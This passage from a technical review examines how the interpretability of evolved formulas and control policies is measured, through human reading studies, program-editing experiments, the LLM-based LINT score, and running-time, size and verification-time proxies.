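$$0.215 + 0.085\,\text{depth} + 0.090\,\text{size} - 0.257\,\text{blocks} - 0.101\,\text{average block size}$$

Depth is the number of levels in the formula's tree, and a block is a recognisable group of operations and variables, such as $0.1t$. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, but a fit to 25 formulas and 20 people is weak evidence about other formulas and readers.

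According to this formula, nesting makes an expression harder, and splitting it into small groups makes it easier. The two 11-node expressions in the table illustrate the effect of splitting. The sum of logarithms, which has four small blocks, has a predicted difficulty of 0.40, while the other, which has two larger blocks, has a predicted difficulty of 0.53. Adding another three-node block still makes an expression harder overall, because the block and its plus sign add four nodes, which raise the difficulty by 0.36, while the higher block count lowers it by only 0.26.

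Both studies found that nesting makes programs harder to understand than their size alone would predict. Their results differ on how much length matters, and the 2020 survey more closely matches the conditions of a reader who can keep the program in view.

### When readers guide the search

Virgolin and colleagues also used their score inside GP, as a second goal alongside accuracy, and compared this with minimising size on 13 data sets. With the score, GP often found formulas that were longer but had fewer nested functions. On most of the data sets, the more accurate of these formulas fitted better than those found by minimising size. The researchers themselves judged the new formulas "arguably more interpretable".

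In a follow-up, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, 2021) recruited 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden. GP searched for formulas that predict Boston house prices or classify German credit applicants. During the search, each student saw pairs of these formulas and clicked on the more interpretable one. A neural network learned to predict the student's choices, and GP used its predictions as its second goal.

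After about ten minutes, the students compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones that GP had found by minimising size or maximising the 2020 score. They did not know which were which. They had no clear preference among the simpler formulas. Among the more complex ones, they preferred their own to those from the 2020 score by almost 15 per cent for house prices and 10 per cent for credit. They also preferred their own to those from minimising size by 20 per cent for house prices, but for credit they preferred the latter by about 7 per cent. The researchers describe the overall preference as "only marginal".

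The students could judge only how the formulas looked, because the researchers did not tell them what the variables meant. A student who saw $x_{12} - x_5$ could not know whether subtracting the two made sense. A screenshot shows the formulas' sizes, 19 and 6, printed underneath them, which may have encouraged students to click on the formula with the smaller number.

The students' networks ranked formulas in similar ways. Two students' networks differed by 0.13 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the difference expected between random ones. The networks' rankings differed from the 2020 score's by about 0.2 and from a ranking by size by about 0.25. This suggests that people share some idea of what makes a formula readable that neither measure fully captures, though a few pairs of students disagreed strongly. Part of the agreement may be an artefact of training,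 because every network learned to imitate the 2020 score before it received any clicks.

In 2024, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues tested a more general version of the system with 42 students, in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*. This time, the students on average preferred the formulas that GP found without their help. They gave only about 50 answers per run, compared with about 100 in 2021, and the new network, which had more inputs, often predicted their choices wrongly. Students who gave many answers tended to prefer their own formulas, so the researchers think the method needs more feedback than most people provided.

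These results don't support replacing a general measure of interpretability with feedback that a user gives by clicking for ten minutes. A control engineer might give better feedback than a student, because the engineer would know what the variables mean and have a reason to care about the answer, but neither study tested this.

### Editing a policy program

People can prefer a formula without being able to use it. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing whether people can use a program, because participants in its experiment had to improve a controller by changing its program.

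The programs control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, picking up markers and putting them down. Their language has loops, conditions, five actions such as `move` and `turnLeft`, and five tests such as `frontIsClear`. A neural network and a search produced these programs, rather than GP. The network learned from random programs to place those with similar behaviour close together in an abstract space, and the search then looked for the points in this space whose programs earned the most reward.

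Three people took part. They could program but did not know the language or the tasks. For each of three imperfect programs, they had 30 minutes to understand it and improve it by changing up to five statements, and then to try again with at most three changes. The screen showed the robot carrying out the current version and the reward it earned. These are the average rewards, out of a maximum of 1:

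| Task | Original | Three changes | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff (add a marker wherever the bottom row has one) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner (put a marker in each corner) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester (collect every marker) | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The paper reports average improvements of 97.1 per cent with three changes and 125 per cent with five. FourCorner accounts for most of this improvement because its reward started at 0.25, and tripling it counts as a 200 per cent improvement. The average reward rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three changes and 0.94 with five, a smaller but still impressive gain.

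It is less clear that the participants achieved this by understanding the programs. The original FourCorner program makes the robot turn right more than twenty times in a row and put down a single marker. One participant kept all those turns and added three statements near the end, which make the robot walk nine squares, put down a marker and turn right, four times over. This solves the task completely, but it is a new solution added to the old program. The participant needed to know where the robot was and which way it was facing after all the turns, and the animation showed both.

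A comparison group that wrote a few statements of its own, given only the animation and the reward, would have shown how much the original program helped.

The Karel language also made the work easier. Anyone can guess what `frontIsClear` tests, but the name R2 in a linear genetic programming (LGP) controller doesn't show what the register holds. Each Karel action has a visible effect, so a programmer can see which statement went wrong. The program also contains its own loops, so a person can follow a whole run by reading it from top to bottom, whereas an LGP controller usually calculates one action and then starts again with new sensor readings.

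### Predicting what a policy will do

Some researchers have directly tested whether people can predict a policy's actions, but with policies that imitate neural networks. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a test in which 30 people trained in reinforcement learning had to work out which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers measured accuracy and response time. They chose this tree because it had the clearest rules of the models they had built.

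*ReShap* (2026) uses a similar task with states from Atari games. In a second task, people watch clips of the original policy and the interpretable one, and rate how much they trust each. The two tasks measure different things, since people may trust a winning policy without understanding how it works.

When the policy in such a test is an imitation, a reader can predict its actions correctly and still be wrong about the original's. Suppose a reader predicts 90 per cent of the tree's actions correctly, and the tree agrees with the original network in 90 per cent of states. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reader's prediction will be right for both the tree and the network only about 81 per cent of the time.

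No study published by December 2026 appears to have given people an LGP controller and tested whether they could read it or predict its actions. Hu and colleagues seem to have run the only check of evolved control policies with outside readers, in which 20 graduate students reported that they understood Python functions written by a language model. They concluded from this that the policies are "fully human-readable".

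Research on ordinary code usually sets a higher standard. In *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on what makes code easier to read. Researchers checked whether participants' answers were correct in 83.3 per cent of the experiments and asked participants for their opinions in 55.6 per cent.

Another recent experiment involves evolved programs but not controllers. In *EvoMaestro* (2026), 12 people fluent in Python used two interfaces to make sense of a search in which a language model writes the programs. They had 15 minutes to find the most promising programs, describe their strategies and spot weaknesses in how the system scored programs. They then rated how well each interface had helped. The experiment could show whether people can follow such a search, but not whether they could predict what a robot would do.

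Kohler and colleagues point out that human studies of policies are costly, which may explain why there are so few. But a small test need not cost much, since the 2020 survey needed little more than a web page and a month's wait. Researchers could show one group of readers a linear program and another group the equivalent formula, and ask both the same questions. This would test Mukhammadnaim's claim that a linear representation "allows for more interpretable solutions", and the similar claim in *Drag reduction of a car model by linear genetic programming control*.

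### From a single formula to a running controller

Until someone runs such a test, the results for formulas are the best available guide to how people would cope with linear programs, but they may be a poor one. In a formula, brackets keep related parts together. In the seven-line cart-pole program, lines 1, 3 and 4 determine the output when the registers start at 0, and line 2, which has no effect, separates the first two. R2 also holds $\theta$ after line 1, $\theta + \omega$ after line 3 and something else after line 5. If grouping helps readers as much as Icke and Rosenberg found, these features should make a listing harder to follow. But a listing can reuse a result without repeating its calculation, which could help.

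The 2020 score doesn't measure the work of turning a program listing into a formula, because the people surveyed were given formulas that had already been simplified automatically. A reader who has traced the cart-pole program as far as $(\theta + \omega)/2$ has done most of that work, and the formula at that point scores 77.1, nearly as much as $\theta + \omega$.

Prediction errors also matter more when a program runs repeatedly. Suppose a reader can predict a single action with 95 per cent accuracy, an excellent result in a survey. At 40 actions a second, the reader has about a 13 per cent chance of predicting a whole second correctly, if the errors are independent. Some errors will be harmless because a good controller corrects for small disturbances, so a reader who gets a few pushes wrong may still correctly predict that the pole will stay up.

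The survey questions also supplied every input, whereas someone following a controller has to work out the new sensor readings after each step. If the registers keep their values between steps, a test would also have to show their contents, because without them even a question about a single step might have no answer.

The survey's questions about behaviour over an interval should apply to control policies better than its questions about single values. If a program resets its registers, and a reader can show that a motor command is positive for every possible sensor reading, then the command stays positive at every time step, however the robot moves.

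## Automatic measures used in place of human readers

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) suggests that reading tests for control programs are rare because participants need to understand both programming and the task. Kohler and colleagues add that such tests take time, need a variety of participants and raise ethical questions. Both teams therefore looked for measures that need no human readers. Bashir and colleagues used language models as readers, while Kohler and colleagues measured running time, program size and the time needed for formal verification.

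### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

The LINT score (short for LLM-based interpretability) rests on a simple idea. If a program is easy to understand, it should be possible to explain it in plain words well enough for someone else to write it again. LINT tests this with three copies of a language model:

1. The explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language. Its instructions are to explain the program to someone who wants to learn about it, without going line by line or using programming jargon. It may include numbers.
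2. The verifier checks the explanation for jargon and for keywords of the programming language. If there are any, the explainer writes a new explanation.
3. The reconstructor receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes five programs.
4. Each of the five runs on the same inputs or game situations as the original. The one that behaves most like the original gives the score.

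The verifier is meant to detect explanations that only restate the code in words. Without it, the explainer could repeat the program line by line, and even a neural network would get a high score if the explanation listed all its weights.

For a set $\Pi$ of $n$ programs, the score is the average

$$\text{LINT}(\Pi, B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} B\big(\pi,\ \mathcal{L}_r(\mathcal{L}_e(\pi, G, C),\ G)\big)$$

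where $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the explainer, $\mathcal{L}_r$ the reconstructor, $G$ the description of the language and $C$ the rules for explanations. $B$ compares the behaviour of two programs and usually runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical behaviour.

Keeping the best of five attempts inflates the score. If an explanation is so vague that each attempt has only a one in five chance of succeeding, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the five will. A person who had only the explanation could not tell which attempt was right.

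### Scores for readable and obfuscated programs

Bashir and colleagues tested LINT with GPT-4 on programs they had reason to think were easy or hard to read. They began with ten tasks, such as sorting, finding prime numbers and playing noughts and crosses. For each task they had an ordinary C program and a winning entry from a contest for the most unreadable C code. LINT gave all the ordinary programs 1.0 and all the contest entries 0.0.

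In one task, the program had to print all the ways of choosing some but not all items from a list. The readable version has 13 lines and the contest entry has four, so measuring size would have wrongly ranked the contest entry as more readable. The contest entry marks an item by flipping one bit of its first letter. GPT-4's explanation described the marked items as "greater than normal", which nobody could use to rebuild the program.

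These programs differ so much that almost any sensible measure would separate them, so the second test is more informative. It used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build, train units and fight. Ten policies were Java programs written by people. The other 20 were written in a small language made for the game and came from 2L, a system that finds policies by playing against itself. Bashir and colleagues then added code that didn't affect the policies' behaviour. The 2L policies got 10 extra lines at level 1 and 23 at level 2, and the Java policies got 38 and 71.

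They compared behaviour in three ways, because two quite different strategies can share most of their actions when so many of those actions consist of workers collecting resources:

| Policies | Comparison with the rebuilt program | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2L | Share of situations with the same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 2L | Share of matches with the same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
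| 2L | Difference in units and resources (lower is closer) | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 |
| Human | Share of situations with the same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human | Share of matches with the same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Human | Difference in units and resources (lower is closer) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

All six rows get worse as the amount of useless code grows. For the 2L policies, the raw action scores understate the fall, because Bashir and colleagues found that each policy chose the same action as another picked at random from the same 20 in 73.3 per cent of situations. On a scale where a random pick scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1, the action scores are 0.79, 0.50 and 0, so at level 2 the explanation was no better than a random pick.

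The human-written policies scored higher throughout. This fits the assumption that people write readable code, but GPT-4's training data must also have contained far more Java than examples of a language made for one game.

### Useless code in the test and in evolved programs

The obfuscation in the second test closely resembles the useless code that evolution leaves in programs. One of the added snippets tells units to harvest resources when they are of a type that cannot harvest. A reader has to know the rules of the game to see that it does nothing, just as a reader of the seven-line cart-pole program has to know that R0 starts at 0. The proportion of useless code is similar too. Bashir and colleagues print a ten-line 2L policy as a typical example, and adding 10 or 23 lines to it would make 50 or 70 per cent of the program useless, which is within the range that Brameier measured in evolved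 linear programs.

A raw linear program could therefore get a low LINT score even if the few lines that matter are simple. Researchers who use LINT on LGP should score each program before and after deleting the structural introns, to measure how much of the difficulty a simple algorithm can remove.

No person read the programs, so the test doesn't show whether people would find the padded ones harder to interpret by a similar amount. Bashir and colleagues reasonably assumed that more useless code makes a program less interpretable. They call user studies the "gold standard" and present LINT as a supplement that takes fewer resources.

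Their worked example also shows that a misleading explanation can get a high score. One line of the ten-line policy makes units attack any enemy within range. According to GPT-4's explanation, units that cannot train a worker "remain idle" and guard the base. A person who had only the explanation would expect these units to stand still. The rebuilt program still contains the correct attack command, perhaps because the game language calls this command "idle" and the reconstructor had the description of the language.

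The rebuilt program also lacks a loop that gives training workers priority over everything else. This makes no difference in the matches played, because the player has too few resources at the start for anything that would compete with training workers. If the players started with more resources, the two programs might behave differently.

The score can miss rare faults for the same reason, since it depends on situations that occurred. For example, given the evolved cart-pole function with the faulty "safety override", an explainer that relied on the heading would describe an override that saves the pole, and the reconstructor would write one that works. The reconstructed program would differ from the original only in the rare states where the pole is about to fall, so the score would be close to 1 even though the explanation had missed the worst mistake in the code.

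### How the choice of language model affects the score

All these scores come from GPT-4. Current models are far stronger, and a LINT score depends on the model as well as the program. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) uses almost the same loop of describing and rebuilding code, but to grade language models. On one set of short Python functions, the share rebuilt correctly ranged from 8.3 per cent with the weakest model to 40.2 per cent with the strongest. Every model was given the same functions, so their readability could not explain the difference.

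Models have also become better at the kind of code that GPT-4 failed on. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) reports that models with strong reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, consistently beat others on heavily obfuscated code. If someone repeated the LINT test today, the contest entries would probably score above zero, although people would find them as hard as ever. A perfect explainer and reconstructor would give every program a score of 1, as long as the rules for explanations let them describe it. The score would then show little more than that the program can be inspected, which is true of any evolved program. Models may not reach that point on every test, since *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) found that they still lost or invented details when they had to recover an input exactly. But LINT requires only similar behaviour, which is easier.

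One remedy is to limit the length of the explanation, so that a stronger model cannot raise the score just by writing a longer and more exact one. Allamanis and colleagues allowed 128 characters, which forced models to compress their explanations. "Push in the direction of the current velocity" takes 45 characters, but no 128-character description in ordinary words would be enough to rebuild the hopper's third motor command.

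Another precaution is to measure how well the reconstructor does without an explanation. In the tests of Allamanis and colleagues, 30.4 of the strongest model's 40.2 points came from the description, while the weakest model did slightly better without one. Bashir and colleagues similarly asked GPT-4 for a good policy for the same map without giving it an explanation. The best of five attempts reproduced the original policy's results in 42 per cent of matches, against 84 per cent with an explanation, so the explanations clearly helped.

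This check would matter even more for the standard control problems. Textbooks and tutorials contain many cart-pole controllers, so a language model told only that a program "balances a pole" could write one that often chooses the same action as the original. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of shortcut in a related test, in which language models had to predict a text classifier's answers after seeing explanations of how it worked. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a model that always gave the correct answer would match the classifier only half the time. Without any explanations or examples, the language models still matched it more than 70 per cent of the time on several data sets, and explanations changed their predictions little.

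Poché and colleagues hid the class names to block this shortcut, but the highest scores then went to an "explanation" that only revealed which hidden label stood for "surgeon". They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

Names within a program can also be a shortcut. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that was given a function called `binomialCoefficient` and applied the textbook formula for that name instead of following the code. A linear program with registers R0 to R2 has no such names, so it would probably get a lower LINT score than a Python function with the same logic. The lower score would be partly justified, because people rely on names as well.

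Other details of the set-up also affect such scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studies measures in which one model describes what part of a neural network responds to and another uses the description to predict that part's activity. It concludes that the scores vary mainly because of choices in the procedure. LINT scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the models, instructions and number of attempts are the same.

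No published study appears to have used LINT on evolved controllers. Kohler and colleagues mention it but decided against language models because they are inefficient for large experiments. (They also describe LINT as a measure of perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. It actually compares the behaviour of programs.)

### Do people and language models find the same code hard?

An automatic substitute for human readers should do worse on the programs that people find difficult, even if it is less capable than they are overall. There is some evidence that language models do. Abdelsalam, Peitek and Maurer (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, recorded programmers' brain activity while they read clean and confusing code. Where the programmers showed signs of confusion, a language model's perplexity tended to jump.

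In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked seven small language models and 50 computer science students to predict the output of short Python or JavaScript functions, which were either in their original form or obfuscated in one of four ways. The difficulty of the tasks for the students correlated moderately with their difficulty for models trained to reason (0.30 to 0.47). For the other models, which were trained to write code or follow instructions, the correlation was at most 0.10.

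The model whose results correlated most strongly with people's got only 6 per cent of the original functions right, while the most accurate model, at 64 per cent, had a correlation of 0.37. A researcher who wants a stand-in for people should therefore choose the model that agrees with them best, which may not be the most accurate one. Le and colleagues did not test larger models or code padded with useless lines, so their results do not directly support the obfuscation test behind LINT.

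All the original functions had fewer than 15 lines, yet the students predicted only 40 per cent of the outputs correctly. Replacing the names with meaningless ones reduced this to 39 per cent, while scrambling the order of execution reduced it to 34 per cent. If this holds for controllers, using registers instead of named variables may hinder readers less than a complicated path through the program does. But the functions came from programming exercises, where readers learn less from a name such as `grain_size` than they would in a control program.

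### Running time and size in bytes

Kohler and colleagues did not use language models. To get many policies to compare, they trained small ones to imitate large neural networks. While the small policy controls the system, the large network supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and the small policy learns from these corrections. This produced about 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for simple control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. All of them were weighted sums, decision trees or small networks, and none were evolved programs.

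The team unfolded the best policies into plain Python and measured running time per action, as a proxy for the work of calculating one answer, and size in bytes, as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. These correspond to the two ways Lipton thought a model could be simulatable.

Unfolding the policies was essential. Without it, the measurements hardly reflected the calculations inside a policy, so policies of the same type had almost the same measured running time and size however many parameters they contained.

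Kohler and colleagues found that trees were more interpretable than networks when judged by running time, but that networks could be more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. For example, a hypothetical cart-pole tree with 127 questions in seven levels would need only seven comparisons to choose an action, but its listing would contain all 127 questions and 128 possible answers. A network with two hidden layers of four units would do 40 multiplications for every action, but would fit into about 20 lines of Python.

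A linear genetic program without conditions is like the network in this respect, because every line runs every time. Its running time therefore rises with its size, and useless lines add to both unless someone deletes them first. A tangled program graph is more like the tree, because each decision uses only some of its teams.

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures agree with earlier research. Their running-time results match user studies that found trees easier to understand than equations, and their size results match Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. This agreement supports the measures less than it seems to, because the team could have cited either the user studies or Lipton no matter which type of policy had come out ahead.

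Computing time also differs from human effort. A computer multiplies two numbers about as fast as it compares them. A person can see at a glance that 0.05 is less than 0.1 but needs a calculator to multiply 30.83 by 0.0137. The hopper command $\sin(e^{s_8})$ runs faster than a sum of 15 variables, although the sum is much easier to reason about.

Neither measure can register what a reader discovers by rearranging a policy. To illustrate the translation into Python, Kohler and colleagues print a mountain car policy that calculates three weighted sums, one for each action, and takes the action with the largest:

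| Action | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575 |
| Do not push | −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054 |

Subtracting the third sum from the first shows that, on nearly all of the track, the car pushes left when its velocity is below 0.013 + 0.044 × position. Otherwise it pushes right, or coasts if it is already moving fast to the right. This is close to the rule Hein and colleagues evolved, but a reader who saw only nine constants might not notice. The policy's running time and size would be the same whether or not the reader noticed.

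The measures would be more convincing if they predicted how long people take. The Ms. Pac-Man test in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* recorded people's average response time, the human counterpart of running time. But it used only one decision tree, so it cannot show whether human and computer times rise together. *ReShap* credits its test of whether people can work out a policy's actions to Kohler and colleagues, whose own measurements involved no people.

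### Verification time

Some researchers have proposed judging a policy by how long it takes to prove things about it. Kohler and colleagues give the example of a moon lander that should not push itself towards the ground when it is already low. A verification program searches for any state below a chosen height in which the policy would do this. If it finds one, the lander may crash. If it proves that none exists, the policy is safe in this respect for every state in the range, including those that never came up in simulation.

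The team generated 500 random questions of this kind for each task and timed the ones where no such state exists. Verification time rose steeply with the policy's running time and size. They take this as further support for their measures, and it gives engineers a practical reason to prefer small policies whether or not anyone reads them.

However, Kohler and colleagues verified only neural networks. Trees need different software, and times from two programs would not be comparable. The test therefore shows that small networks are quicker to verify than large ones, but not that trees are quicker than networks. Most of the random questions probably also had no practical meaning, and they say that choosing questions that cover all the real risks is an unsolved problem.

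An LGP controller would be a natural candidate for all three measurements because it is already a sequence of simple operations. Kohler and colleagues say their method does not depend on how a policy was learned. Loops would need extra work because a loop, when written out, can have a different length at every time step.

### Explanations of evolved rules by language models

LINT uses an explanation to test a program. *EvoSpeak* produces explanations for users, who may never look at the formula, so the accuracy of those explanations matters a great deal.

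The evolved rules decide which machine does what next in factories where new jobs keep arriving. ChatGPT 4.0 uses earlier rules to write new ones for the first generation, and at the end it explains the best evolved rule. The paper describes a plan to assess these explanations for clarity, fidelity and usefulness, but reports no such assessment. Its results cover the rules' performance, the variables they use and the diversity of the population.

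The only full sample of ChatGPT's output comes from the first stage, where it describes earlier evolved rules, and the sample contains a clear mistake. According to ChatGPT, the rule labelled i3 "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". Slack is the time a job has to spare before its deadline. The formula uses transport time, processing times, the number of operations left and the length of the queue, but it contains neither slack nor the due date. A manager who believed the explanation would wrongly expect the rule to hurry jobs close to their deadline.

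ChatGPT's explanation of the next rule, i4, is that it "balances waiting time, job weight, and remaining work". The explanation omits that these three quantities have no effect on the first part of the formula whenever the machine's waiting time is greater than the job's weight, which is only 1, 2 or 4. That part is the smaller of two products. One product contains the length of the queue minus itself, so it is always 0. The other is positive in those cases, so the smaller product is 0.

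Maddigan, Lensen and Xue (2024), in *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models*, checked a chatbot's explanations of evolved formulas by hand against the formulas themselves in three case studies. Users can ask the chatbot about the formulas, which summarise large sets of data and do not control anything. The researchers report no accuracy score and leave tests with users to future work. During development, they saw the model make things up. When they asked ChatGPT about GP-MaL, one of their methods, it replied that the name stood for "Generative Pretrained Transformer for Malicious Software".

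Even the accurate answers can say little about how a formula works. One formula combines three measurements of a wine. Asked to explain it, the chatbot correctly named them as proline (an amino acid), colour intensity and alcohol, and added some general facts about wine. But the measurements are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and with this information the formula reduces to

$$\text{sigmoid}\big(\max(0,\ \text{proline} - \text{colour})\big) \times (\text{colour} + \text{alcohol} + 0.595)$$

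The first factor lies between 0.5 and 0.73. The result is therefore mainly the sum of colour and alcohol, and high proline can increase it by up to 46 per cent. The chatbot's answer only listed the inputs the formula uses.

A computer could easily catch some of these errors by comparing the variables named in an explanation with those in the formula. This comparison would have exposed the mistake about slack. LINT's second half would be a stronger test. If a language model rebuilt rule i3 from ChatGPT's description, the new rule would probably use slack and make different decisions. The researchers could not tell from a low score whether the explanation or the rule was at fault, but they would know to check before showing the explanation to a user.

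### Easy to verify but hard to read

The automatic measures capture different things, and each can change while the program stays just as hard for a person:

| Measure | What it captures | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| LINT | How easily one language model can explain the program to another | A stronger model |
| Running time | The computing effort for one action | A faster built-in function |
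| Size in bytes | The amount of text to read | Longer variable names |
| Verification time | How easily software can prove a chosen property | Different verification software |

The hopper's third motor command always stays between −1 and 1, because its outermost function is a sine and the small constant inside the logarithm prevents an undefined result. A reader can prove this in a few seconds without understanding what the rest of the formula does.

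Scheduling rules provide another example. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, search for programs that choose between well-known factory rules, and describe the results as human-readable. One program uses the rule "most work remaining first" whenever

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

The five variables have clear definitions. For instance, $AM$ is the share of machines that are free, and $LD$ describes how evenly the machines are loaded. A computer can prove that the condition always holds within given limits just by setting each variable to its least favourable value and checking that the sum is still positive. A factory manager would find it much harder to say what the sum means, or why free machines should count against this rule and free operations in favour of it.

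A policy can also be easy to read but hard to verify. Anyone can read the short mountain car rule, and it is easy to prove which way the car will push in a given state. Proving that the car will reach the top is harder, because the proof has to cover dozens of steps and include the shape of the hill. Kohler and colleagues used only questions about a single action to measure verification time.
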